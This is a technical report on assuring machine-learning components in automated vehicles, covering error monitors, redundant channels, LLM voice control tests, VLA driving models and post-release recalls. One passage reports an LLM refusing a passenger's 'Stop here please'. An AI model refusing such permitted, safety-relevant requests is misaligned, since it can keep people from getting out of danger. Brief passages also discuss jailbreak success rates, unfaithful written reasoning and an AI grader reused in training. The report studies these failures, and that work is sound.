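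The monitor needs YOLOv8's internal features, so a buyer could not build it around a detector whose internals are inaccessible. A simpler version used only DINO's features and a record of where YOLOv8 had failed, which a buyer could collect. It reached 69.1%, which gave about a quarter of the full monitor's improvement, and in bad weather it did slightly worse than no monitor.

These figures also overstate how useful the monitor would be for driving. Software that sorts photographs can set doubtful ones aside, but a car still has to drive through the street the camera is showing. Rejecting a frame helps only if the car can do something safer in the meantime.

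In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor on driving data. The monitor summarises the internal activations of a lidar detector over four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates whether the detector has missed any road user up to 50 metres ahead in a corridor 11 metres wide. The detector had missed at least one in 15% of the test frames. The table gives the monitor's false-alarm rate, which is the share of miss-free frames that it flags. The last two columns convert this rate for a car that processes ten frames a second and has the same share of frames with a miss.

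| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False-alarm rate | False alarms an hour | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 7,300 | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 15,300 | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 19,600 | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 23,200 | 18% |

Using four frames instead of one slightly reduced the false-alarm rate at the strictest of these settings, from 82% to 76%. Even then, an alarm is correct 18% of the time, while a frame picked at random contains a miss 15% of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the monitor should supplement other evidence and not raise alarms on its own.

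### Uncertainty estimates from outside the model

The detector's own confidence scores are no substitute. In the same tests, the highest score in each frame predicted misses worse than chance did, probably because frames with misses contain more objects, including at least one that the detector recognises with high confidence.

The uncertainty wrapper, developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, treats the component as a black box and estimates the probability of a particular error from the conditions around it. Engineers build one in five steps:

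1. They define the error, such as giving a traffic sign the wrong class.
2. They list conditions that affect accuracy and that the car can measure, such as rain, darkness or a steamed-up lens.
3. They run labelled recordings through the component and use a decision tree to sort the results into groups with different error rates.
4. They run fresh recordings through it and calculate an upper limit on the error rate in each group.
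5. They add a scope check, for instance whether the car's GPS position lies in the country for which they intend the component.

On the road, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and combines that group's limit with the result of the scope check. A developer can build a wrapper in any of the four positions, because it needs only inputs, outputs and labelled recordings.

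*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on series of ten images of German traffic signs, with artificial rain, darkness, dirt and blur based on real weather records. The network misclassified 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced this to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. If the errors had been independent, a vote over ten images would have been wrong less than once in 1,000, but rain and dirt last from one image to the next and cause repeated errors.

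The wrapper uses the agreement between successive results to estimate uncertainty. In 65.9% of cases, it gave an upper limit of 0.72% on the chance of error, at 99.9% confidence. That confidence is probably too high, because the team required at least 200 cases in each group of the tree, but those could be ten images each of only 20 signs. The team also left out the scope check and made the calibration and test images in the same way, so the result does not show how the wrapper performs in weather that was simulated inaccurately.

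The tree's estimate can also change abruptly. A little more rain may move the car from a group with a 1% limit to one with a 5% limit. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses this weakness.

If a pedestrian detector misses somebody, it produces no result to which a wrapper could attach an estimate. Engineers can instead define the error for the whole frame, as "missed at least one pedestrian". The estimate then shows that misses are common in rain at dusk, so the car can slow down, but the estimate cannot show which frames contain a miss. Causes that the engineers did not list, such as hooded winter coats, do not affect the estimate.

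### What false alarms cost

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, a monitor raises too many alarms for the car to stop at every flagged frame. At ten frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, and the monitor wrongly flags 1,800 of them, or one every two seconds.

Engineers can require several flagged frames in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. If false flags were independent, five in a row would occur about once every 90 hours of driving. But they tend to persist from frame to frame, for the same reasons that errors in reading traffic signs do. If a flagged frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 1,800 frames flagged each hour form about 360 runs, and about 147 of those last five frames or more. The car would still get a false alarm about every 25 seconds.

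To bring that down to one in 100 hours, the monitor would have to wait for 49 consecutive flagged frames, which takes 4.9 seconds. At 40 km/h the car covers 54 metres in that time, and the pedestrian who steps out from between the vans may be only 16 metres away. A filtered alarm works for fog, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar district, but it comes too late to help with a single missed pedestrian.

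Monitors for prediction have an advantage because the car can soon compare its prediction with where the pedestrian actually went. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checks the resulting sequence of prediction errors for a change in pattern. It judges a monitor by its delay in detecting the change and the average time to a false alarm. Both measures are more useful in a contract than a percentage of frames.

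A standard way to detect such a change is to keep a running total of excess error. Suppose prediction errors are normally about 0.5 metres. At each step, the monitor adds the latest error minus 0.8 metres to the total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches 2 metres. A single error of 1.5 metres adds 0.7 metres, which the next few normal errors bring back to zero. Three in a row bring the total to 2.1 metres and trigger the alarm. Raising the 2-metre limit makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. The method needs only the component's predictions and the tracked positions of other road users.

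### A second channel

The developer can add a second channel, a separate route from a sensor to a list of objects, instead of predicting when the detector will fail. This requires access only to the first channel's output. If the two channels fail independently and each misses one object in 1,000, both will miss the same object once in a million.

They seldom do. Let p be the miss rate of each channel and β the share of its misses that have a cause in common with the other channel. The chance that both miss an object is then:

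βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second about 0.0000009. The two channels together miss about one object in 20,000, fifty times as many as if their misses were independent. The combined rate would stay within two in a million only if common causes accounted for no more than about 0.1% of each channel's misses. Improving the channels one at a time may not help much, because removing half of the separate misses and none of the shared ones leaves the combined rate at about one in 20,000.

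Training data are a common source of shared causes of failure. Two suppliers may have used the same public dataset, which contains few pedestrians at dusk, or hired the same labelling firm, whose instructions left out skateboarders. They may also have started from the same open network or used the same model to propose labels. Their detectors can then miss the same person even if their designs differ.

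A buyer may have no way to discover this, but it can ask each supplier to name the public datasets, starting network, labelling firm and labelling software it used. Those names reveal much less than the data would. Counting joint misses on the same encounters also helps, but by the rule for failure-free tests, showing that the joint rate is below one in 20,000 requires about 60,000 encounters without a joint miss. Testing in rain, glare and darkness will expose common causes sooner, but it does not give the overall rate.

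The surest way to keep two redundant channels from sharing training data is to build one without machine learning, such as an obstacle detector that uses lidar and conventional geometry. Heavy spray, a failed power supply or a wrong clock can still disable both channels. Geometry alone also cannot distinguish an empty bag from something the car must not hit.

The developer also has to decide what the car does when the channels disagree. If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses only the obstacles that both channels miss, but it also brakes for either channel's false alarms. If it brakes only when both channels report an obstacle, false braking becomes rare, but the car misses about one obstacle in 500, more than either channel misses alone.

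### Rule-based limits on the planned path

Rules can also catch an unsafe plan, whatever caused it. Before the car follows a planned path, a separate program uses fixed rules to check that the path stays on the road, that the brakes and tyres can deliver the planned motion, and that the car could stop before reaching anything in its way. If the path fails a check, the car follows a simpler plan that has passed. In a related arrangement called the simplex pattern, a simple, well-verified controller takes over from a complex one.

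These checks need the planned path, the car's speed and a map of the free space around the car. They therefore work even with an end-to-end network, as long as it outputs a path, and the developer does not need access to the network's weights.

The stopping rule reverses the stopping-distance calculation for the scene at dusk to find the highest speed at which the car can stop within the distance it can see. If the parked vans hide everything more than 12 metres ahead at the edge of the lane, that speed is 9.4 m/s, or about 34 km/h, with the same half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². A plan to pass the vans at 40 km/h fails the check, even though no detector has reported anybody. This protects a pedestrian whom the detector would have recognised too late or not at all.

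A rule check depends on accurate obstacle positions. If the program takes them from the detector that missed the pedestrian, the path appears clear and passes the check. The modular model car that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested, for instance, stopped crashing once it had the obstacles' true positions. The free-space map should therefore come from a second channel.

A rule strict enough to allow for a child running out at full speed from behind every van would slow the car to a crawl on most city streets. The developer therefore has to choose a maximum speed to assume for hidden pedestrians, and that assumption belongs in the safety case.

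### Reaching a minimal risk condition

When a monitor or check shows that the car cannot safely continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. To prepare for this, the car keeps computing a fallback path that ends in a stop during normal driving and stores it on a second computer, because the main computer cannot plan one if it has failed. When an alarm persists, the software works out which functions remain and chooses the safest place the car can reach with them. The car then follows the stored path or a new one, switches on its hazard lights and informs the remote staff. After stopping, it holds the brakes and must not set off again until someone has established that it is safe to do so.

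To provide a fallback stop, the developer needs control of the vehicle but no access to any network. The equipment that carries out the stop must survive the fault for long enough to complete it. From 40 km/h, a gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes 5.6 seconds and 31 metres. Driving on at 20 km/h to a lay-by 200 metres away takes 36 seconds, so reaching this safer stopping place requires the damaged car to drive for about six times as long.

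Stopping has its own risks. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing or in front of a fire station may endanger many more people. Moving out of the way can be worse. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over to reduce risk. Because its software had misjudged where the pedestrian had been hit, this manoeuvre dragged the person about 6 metres and caused further injury.

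The right response to an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine. Assume that stopping in the lane of a fast road causes a crash one time in 10,000, and that driving on with a genuine fault causes a crash one time in 100. Stopping then reduces the risk only if more than 1% of alarms are genuine. If the car can reach a hard shoulder, where a stop causes a crash one time in 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 16 to 10 metres and adds a few seconds to the journey, so the car can do it on much weaker evidence of a fault.

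### Whether monitors make up for unknown training

Some engineers argue that these measures make the missing training records unimportant. If a simple guard prevents every dangerous action, the safety case can rest on the guard, and nobody has to know how the supplier trained the detector. This is largely right for some measures, such as the stopping rule, because engineers can read its code, test it at its limits and trace it to a requirement.

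The guard must itself be shown to work. Bloomfield and colleagues build this requirement into their templates through "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might not hold. The developer has to list and answer the defeaters for the monitors, and justify the claim that the guards are sufficient in combination. An obvious defeater for the stopping rule is that the free-space map may be wrong.

Engineers can easily underestimate how much testing it takes to answer a defeater. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 200 and a monitor catches 90% of those misses, one pedestrian in 2,000 goes undetected. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90%, engineers need 29 misses, all of them caught, which takes about 5,800 encounters with pedestrians. Testing the detector and monitor together to show the one-in-2,000 rate directly would take about 6,000 encounters with no uncaught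 miss, so although the monitor makes the car safer, it saves almost no testing.

It does save testing when engineers can cause the failure on purpose, for example by covering a lens 29 times in an afternoon. It is hard to produce 29 misses with unknown causes, and those are the causes that training records might have revealed.

A learned monitor also reintroduces the problem of training data that the buyer did not choose. If a buyer uses DINO to check a detector, the two networks may have gaps in common. A monitor trained on recorded mistakes may overlook a kind of mistake that never occurred in the recordings, such as failing to detect people in wheelchairs. A lidar channel with conventional processing would still register the wheelchair as an obstacle, so it can support more of the safety case than the learned monitor can.

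## General-purpose AI models used in vehicles

Vehicle developers usually have less control over general-purpose models than over other learned components. A large language model (LLM) turns text into text, and a car can use one to interpret a passenger's requests. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and text into driving actions, usually a planned path. These models accept almost any sentence or scene, including many that nobody thought to test, whereas a stop-sign detector only has to find stop signs.

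### Where vehicles use these models

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover sort the uses of LLMs in the car industry by how close they are to controlling the car. Some LLMs only recognise speech for the entertainment system, and some help engineers analyse hazards before a car goes on the road. Others explain the car's decisions as it drives, such as why it is turning. In the riskiest use, the model converts a spoken request into a command that moves the car.

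VLA models plan the driving itself. NVIDIA describes its Alpamayo models as the most widely adopted open VLA models, with more than 500,000 downloads, though few of those downloads will end up in a car. Companies' announced plans are firmer evidence of use. Besides Bolt's planned 25,000 Lucid robotaxis, NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that robotaxis with its full driving software would start carrying Uber passengers in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 and reach 28 markets by 2028. Volvo Cars wants to introduce "eyes-off" and later "mind-off" driving with NVIDIA, according to Evertiq's *Volvo Cars expands Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (2026). PlusAI, which develops driverless trucks, is compressing an Alpamayo model with 10 billion weights into one with 0.5 billion that runs on board, according to AutoConnectedCar's *NVIDIA Autonomous News* (2026).

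Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* reports that in late October 2026, none of NVIDIA's European projects was running as a full commercial service on public roads, and most still needed regulatory approval. Lists of NVIDIA's partners also overstate the use of Alpamayo, because many partners have adopted Hyperion, NVIDIA's set of computers and sensors, which can run other driving software. Nissan, for example, uses Wayve's software, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to swap robotics data problem for a compute problem*.

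### What NVIDIA discloses about Alpamayo

NVIDIA's model card *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) covers the largest model in the family. It gives the model's structure (a 32-billion-weight network that interprets images and text, plus a 2.3-billion-weight part that produces the path), the kinds of sensor, and the amount of driving video. It also lists about 3.7 million synthetic "chain-of-causation" traces, which are short texts that link a driving decision to its causes. The labelling as a whole was partly automatic and partly manual.

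NVIDIA's model card gives much more information than the buyer of a sealed camera usually gets, but it leaves out most of what a safety engineer would ask a supplier. NVIDIA does not state how much of the video shows dusk or rain, which countries it comes from, or what instructions the labellers followed. The company had tested the model on only one type of data-centre processor, and it tells integrators to do additional testing with data from their own use.

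NVIDIA also reports that Alpamayo 2 Super ranks first among nearly 40 models on LingoQA, a test of answering questions about driving scenes, and beats GPT-4o by 23.2 points. This result is a reason to shortlist the model, but a developer cannot use it to calculate risk because it does not measure how often the model misses a pedestrian in any particular ODD.

### Upstream and downstream safety

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain why the two kinds of evidence fit together badly. They call work on the model's general safety "upstream" and work on its safety in a particular use "downstream".

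| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | What the model is capable of | A hazard in a known setting |
| Typical concerns | Help with weapons or cyber-attacks, escape from human control | Physical harm to people nearby |
| Main evidence | Evaluations, and experts who try to make the model misbehave | Analysis of how faults lead to harm |
| Main controls | Further training, filters on inputs | Redundancy, varied designs, highly reliable parts |
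| Timing | Repeated as the model changes | Concentrated before release |

The York researchers think upstream teams should learn to assess risk in context. They give the example of a humanoid robot, which might grip a frail person too hard in a care home. In a factory, the people at risk are probably the maintenance staff. The teams could also learn to look for failures with a shared cause and to avoid relying on a single safeguard.

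Safety engineers can learn what general-purpose models can do and keep evaluating them as they change. They can also use upstream research on how models generally fail, provided they turn it into specific questions. For example, a model can fail because of distributional shift, a difference between the data it learned from and the conditions it meets. McDermid and colleagues consider a car that moves from France to Germany. They ask whether any road signs differ, whether the shared signs have the same meaning, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can recognise them from the same distance. Bolt will face similar questions. It plans to collect data in Madrid and then concentrate on Germany, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026).

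Safety engineers may need no more than one failure per million hours, but McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time in some evaluations. They add that such a rate can be judged acceptable or not only in its context of use. Even a perfect test score may not help much, because by the rule for failure-free tests, 1,000 prompts without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

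An upstream evaluation resembles the assessment of a *safety element out of context*, a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The uses of an LLM vary far more than those of an electric motor, and McDermid and colleagues found even the motor difficult to assess this way, because one carmaker might fit a motor to each wheel and another might fit one to the rear axle.

### Why assurance over the whole lifecycle breaks down

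Feakins and colleagues build on this distinction. Established methods assure a learned component stage by stage, from data collection to testing, and a carmaker could require its supplier to follow them. But the company that trains a general-purpose LLM has usually finished before any carmaker gets involved. It trained the model to predict the next word in text from across the web, so none of its data requirements came from vehicle hazards. The carmaker cannot add that link between hazards and data afterwards, so it has to rely on choosing a suitable model, evaluating it, and limiting and monitoring what it does.

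The argument is sound about data and training, but it applies equally to a finished pedestrian detector, for which a buyer can replace some of the missing evidence with its own tests. This is harder with an LLM, because a buyer cannot list the sentences passengers might say as it can list the conditions under which a camera sees a stop sign. Feakins and colleagues also point out that an LLM's interpretation of a situation is not reliably consistent from one moment to the next, which matters if the car needs a new decision from it every second. Existing standards contain no solution to this problem.

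### Value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 has a few short sections on value alignment, which means that an AI system behaves in line with human values and with what people intend the system to do. Feakins and colleagues match each of the measures it suggests to a method for LLMs:

| Measure in ISO/PAS 8800 | Equivalent for an LLM | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Trying to provoke harmful outputs | The original trainer in general, the vehicle developer in context |
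| Ethical framework | An argument that the system is ethically acceptable | Vehicle developer |
| Value specification | Written instructions to the model, called a system prompt | Vehicle developer |
| Reward modelling | Further training based on ratings of the model's outputs | Mostly the original trainer |
| Robustness testing | Evaluation on a well-defined task | Vehicle developer |

The researchers assign adversarial testing and reward modelling explicitly. The other entries in the last column are inferences from their descriptions.

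A developer can therefore attempt four of the five, but mostly cannot attempt the one that changes the model itself. Value specification is easy to apply but hard to rely on, because the model that may misbehave also interprets the instruction not to. System prompts have had some success elsewhere, but Feakins and colleagues regard them as unproven in safety-critical work until someone tests them in the actual context.

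"Aligned with human values" is also too vague to test. The researchers want every safety case to define the phrase for the use in question. For a robotaxi, one testable definition might be that the car begins to stop within a second of any request to stop, unless stopping there would be more dangerous than driving on.

### Thirty spoken commands

To see what evidence such a safety case would need, the team tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. The speech recogniser Whisper turns the spoken request into text. An LLM reads the text and a prompt describing the situation, then picks a script, such as "change lane left" or "stop", that operates the car.

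The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for a motorway, a junction and a car park, and did this with each of four LLMs. They measured the delay and compared each LLM's choices with those of a simple keyword-matching program.

| Model | Mean delay | Distance covered at 100 km/h | Longest delay | Agreement with the keyword program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 51 m | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 (57%) |
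| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 86 m | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 101 m | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (LLM only) | 486 m | 105 s | 19 of 30 (63%) |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 86 metres during a 3.1-second delay. In a city at 40 km/h, it travels 34 metres past the point where the passenger asked it to stop. The longest delays matter more for safety than the average delays, and the models rank differently on them. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest on average, but its slowest response took slightly longer than GPT-5.2's.

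Gemini 3 Flash Preview generates written reasoning before its answer, which accounts for much of its delay. The team gave up on testing a larger Gemini model because it was even slower.

The agreement rates are harder to interpret, because the keyword program is an unreliable guide to the right answer. For "Please speed up", it chose a change to the left lane. All four LLMs did the same, so each earned a point for a choice that might alarm a passenger. Feakins and colleagues warn that a disagreement may mean either that the LLM understood the request better or that it chose something unsafe. The ranking is also poorly supported, because the best and worst models differ by four commands and their 95% confidence intervals, roughly 52–83% and 39–73%, overlap widely.

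In one case, someone said "Stop here please" at a junction and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." Chatbot makers train models to refuse some requests as a safeguard. A model that refuses too readily is merely annoying on a website, but in a car it can keep a passenger from getting out of danger.

Other faults began with the speech recogniser. In one run, it returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to move to the left lane. In another, it transcribed an English request to leave the car park as Welsh. GPT-5.2 still correctly chose the exit, but the car had acted on a badly garbled transcript.

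The team presents these results as proof that such failures can happen and makes no claim about how often they do. Thirty commands are too few to establish a rate, since a model that refused none of them might still refuse almost 10% of similar commands. The test also does not measure how well an LLM drives, because it used commands from an occupant and a Level 4 car has to drive safely without any. The makers have since replaced all four models, so the exact delays and agreement rates are out of date. A developer who wants to use a newer model should repeat the test with many more commands and with the right answers agreed in advance.

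### Smaller models on board

Feakins and colleagues' conclusion that models which reason in writing are unsuitable for cars is fair for the configurations they tested, but it no longer holds as a general rule. In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a VLA model with 2 billion weights that runs on an in-vehicle computer. It writes out its reasoning only when a situation requires it, which saves time in routine driving.

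The model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a planned path. This figure comes from an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, so a buyer should measure it again. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 5 metres in that time, compared with 86 metres during GPT-5.2's mean delay in the voice test. The tasks differ, since one is path planning and the other is speech interpretation, but the comparison shows that a reasoning model can be fast enough to take part in driving. In the example of the pedestrian at dusk, 190 milliseconds would use more than a third of the half-second allowed between the first usable measurement and braking.

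凤凰网 reports that NVIDIA designed the model to run ten times a second. Each plan takes longer than a tenth of a second, so the computer would have to start processing new images before finishing the previous ones. The developer should measure both the average and longest delays, with separate measurements for when the model reasons, because those moments are likely to be the difficult ones.

NVIDIA reports that training the model in a simulator, with rewards for good driving, improved its driving performance there by 48.9% over the best earlier version. The developer also needs to know how often the model fails, which a relative improvement doesn't show. A model trained in a simulator may learn that simulator's quirks.

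NVIDIA also scores the model's written reasoning with a second model, AlpaJudge, which it calibrated against human judgements. But it also used AlpaJudge to select training examples and to reward Alpamayo 2 Edge during training. A high AlpaJudge score is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning, much as a test set loses its value once a supplier has tuned a network to it. People who had no part in the training should grade a sample of the reasoning.

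### Guardrails and fine-tuning

A guardrail is a measure that limits what a general-purpose model takes in or does. System prompts are the easiest kind to add. Talk2Drive has a stronger one, since the LLM can only choose from a fixed list of scripts. But any script can be dangerous at the wrong moment, such as a lane change when the next lane is occupied, so the car still needs independent rules that check the planned path.

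Conventional code would have caught the worst faults in the voice test. A few lines can reject an empty transcript and ask the passenger to repeat the request. A keyword rule or a button can trigger a stop without involving the LLM, and the researchers' keyword program chose "stop" for the request that GPT-3.5 Turbo refused. Using conventional code for these cases follows Salay and Czarnecki's advice to use machine learning only where a conventional program is inadequate.

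Some developers use a second AI model to check the first. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models derived from the same base model may share its limitations, even if they are fine-tuned differently. This could happen if a developer uses Alpamayo to label test recordings and also distills a driving model from it. If Alpamayo misses people in wheelchairs, the driving model may miss them too and still pass the test, because the labels omit them.

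Feakins and colleagues think that any developer using an LLM for control would have to fine-tune it thoroughly for the task. With a closed model, this is possible only if the provider offers fine-tuning. They also cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the data seemed harmless. A carmaker that fine-tunes an LLM so that it no longer refuses requests to stop might also make it more willing to obey a request to reverse into traffic. Engineers therefore need to test again after every round of fine-tuning, both for refusing safe requests and for obeying dangerous ones.

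### Safety case patterns for SimLingo

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) address these two kinds of mistake in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*. They work at York University in Toronto (not the University of York) and Japan's National Institute of Informatics. They study SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images, follows written instructions and comments on what it is doing.

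The RAISE method begins with a conventional hazard analysis. The team lists what SimLingo should be able to do, such as interpreting camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions. They then consider what would happen if each function failed in each of nine driving situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing. The results go into two reusable templates for parts of a safety case. Engineers use one to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones. Because the same instruction can be safe on an empty road and dangerous at a busy junction, each template breaks its claim down by driving situation until engineers can attach evidence to each part.

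To fill in the second template, Yu and colleagues add "safe events" to the hazard analysis, which describe what should happen when the car obeys a reasonable instruction. They do not rate the risk of these events because they do not consider them hazardous. The refusal in the Talk2Drive test suggests that they should, since ignoring a safe instruction can itself be dangerous. The SimLingo team justifies the second claim mainly by the need to reach the destination without collecting too many penalty points in the simulator. A developer of real vehicles should rate the risk of the car failing to obey in each situation.

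The templates also show how much testing the two claims would take. To show with 95% confidence that the model wrongly accepts fewer than 1% of dangerous instructions in each of the nine situations, the developer would need 299 trials without a mistake in each situation, or 2,691 in total. The claim about safe instructions would need another 2,691. A simulator can easily run all 5,382 trials, but somebody has to write varied instructions and decide which are dangerous in which scene.

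Yu and colleagues completed only part of SimLingo's safety case, and all of it concerns driving in a simulator. They have not yet covered ambiguous instructions or instructions that a passenger words to mislead the model. For now, the templates are most useful as a list of claims that a developer of any instruction-following car would have to support. These claims are starting to matter in practice, since drivers can also direct Alpamayo 1.5 with spoken or written commands.

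### What open weights make possible

RAISE relies on a system's documents and outputs, so engineers could apply it to a closed model too. However, the weights of SimLingo and Alpamayo are open to study. The table compares what a developer can do with a closed model that runs on its maker's servers and with a model whose weights the developer has.

| Practice | Closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
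| Test the outputs on private recordings | Yes, but the provider receives them | Yes, in private |
| Keep the tested version unchanged | Only if the provider agrees | Yes |
| Measure delays on the vehicle's computer | No | Yes, if the model fits |
| Fine-tune or distil the model | Only as the provider permits | Yes, if the licence permits |
| Read internal activations or inject faults | No | Yes |
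| Inspect the original training data | No | No, unless the trainer publishes it |

Keeping the model version fixed may be the most valuable of these. A safety case covers one particular model, so if the provider updates or withdraws that model, the developer can no longer rely on the evidence. A developer with the weights can store the file, record its digital fingerprint and run the same tests years later.

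With open weights, a vehicle developer that has the staff and computers can also do the reward modelling itself instead of leaving it to the original trainer. Access to the model's internal features lets developers build stronger monitors, like the one that Zimmermann and colleagues built around YOLOv8.

Engineers can use the weights to check whether a model's explanations are genuine. NVIDIA presents Alpamayo's written reasoning as a way to inspect decisions and as support for work under ISO/PAS 8800. But a model might output "slowing for the pedestrian" when it is slowing for another reason. McDermid and colleagues raise the same doubt about an earlier OpenAI model's written reasoning. With the weights, engineers can replace the sentence with "the road is clear", keep the images unchanged and compare the two planned paths. If the path hardly changes over several hundred scenes, the text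 has little influence on the driving and should not be used as evidence of why the car acted. They can also remove the pedestrian from the images and check whether both the text and the path change.

A developer can have a model's billions of weights and still be far from understanding how it works. Feakins and colleagues judge that attempts to interpret LLMs have had only limited success so far, and experiments on the largest Alpamayo model need data-centre hardware. NVIDIA also keeps its training video private, so developers cannot check which kinds of road user are missing from it.

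## Monitoring, updates and retraining after release

A developer that buys a trained model often cannot tell which kinds of road user are missing from the training data until its cars encounter them. Even a developer that trained its own components can test only a small part of what a fleet encounters in a year. Once the cars are in service, the developer has to keep checking whether the claims in its safety case hold, and change the cars or where they drive if a claim fails.

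### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a limit, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the fleet exceeds the limit, the claim is in doubt. Injuries alone make a poor indicator because they are rare. If a developer permits one severe injury per 100 million miles, and its 1,000 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year, a fleet exactly at the limit would cause one about every two years. Engineers therefore also count less serious events that happen more often.

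| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 pedestrians at dusk | Share of pedestrians seen by lidar that the detector reports late or never | Outputs of both channels |
| The car leaves service before rain exceeds its limit | Minutes driven above the limit per 1,000 hours | Rain measurements |
| The car stays stopped for a school bus | Departures while the bus's stop arm is out, per 1,000 encounters | Video and the car's movements |

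These indicators don't require the training data or the weights, but they do require a count of encounters as well as failures, because ten late detections a month may be an improvement if the fleet has doubled. The lidar comparison misses anyone neither channel detects, so people also need to label some randomly chosen recordings.

### Collecting field data

Storing everything the sensors record would be too expensive, so a car can hold the last minute in memory and save it after a trigger such as hard braking, a disagreement between channels, an alarm from a monitor or a call to remote staff. These triggers capture only the kinds of event that engineers expected. A small random sample of ordinary driving can reveal others and gives a less biased estimate of how often they occur.

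The recording should include the software version and what each component passed to the next. Without the predictions and planned paths, engineers can see that the car set off too early but not why. If a sealed camera outputs only detections, the developer can mount a second camera beside it to record the scene.

In the DL-SPICE template, Li and colleagues assign the vehicle maker to watch for anomalies, gradual loss of performance and new difficult cases. The maker's report to the supplier may describe the type of failure, its severity and likely causes such as weather or lighting. The template assumes that components do not learn while driving, so a detector changes only when someone installs a new version.

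### Deciding whether an event shows a new weakness

Engineers first reconstruct the event and check whether the car was inside its ODD. One of Li and colleagues' sample failures involves an image taken in extreme weather outside the ODD. The detector was not required to work in those conditions, but the car should not have been driving in them, so the event may reveal a weakness in how the car recognises the limits of its ODD.

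Next, engineers replay the recording of the failure through the same software to see whether it repeats, and search the fleet's logs for similar events. They can then compare the rate of these events with the rate in the safety case. Suppose the safety case allows for an average of two late detections a month and the fleet records six. If the true rate were still two, six or more would occur in about 1.7% of months. That justifies an investigation, though a developer tracking 60 independent indicators like this should expect about one false alarm a month.

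A single event can be enough if it contradicts a claim outright. Waymo changed its whole fleet's operations after one car entered floodwater.

### Restricting the ODD or changing the software

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how an empty robotaxi responded to a flooded road on 20 April 2026. On a road with a 40 mph limit, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later it decided on a recall, which for a robotaxi company can mean changing software or operating limits without bringing a car to a garage. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy.

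A developer that controls where its cars drive could impose such a limit without asking a supplier. The only drawback is lost trips, and the restriction gives engineers time to find the cause.

Developers may need time to correct a fault found after release. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks on Phoenix freeways in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find and address the root causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

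The update improves the car's recognition of construction zones. It also makes the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in one, and gives construction zones more priority over other freeway hazards. A company that buys a finished detector could make the last two changes without altering the detector, provided the company controls the planning software.

### Retraining under ISO/PAS 8800

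If neither a restriction nor a change to the surrounding software is enough, the component needs retraining. The table applies ISO's post-release steps to a purchased detector that misses people in wheelchairs.

| Step | Work | Does it need the party that trained the detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Field data collection | Save and label encounters with wheelchair users | No |
| Field risk evaluation | Estimate how often the car would fail to stop, and the likely harm | No |
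| Countermeasures | Compare lower speeds, more reliance on lidar, and retraining | Only to judge what retraining could achieve |
| Retraining | Add recordings, correct labels, train and convert the network | Yes, unless the developer has the weights and may fine-tune them |
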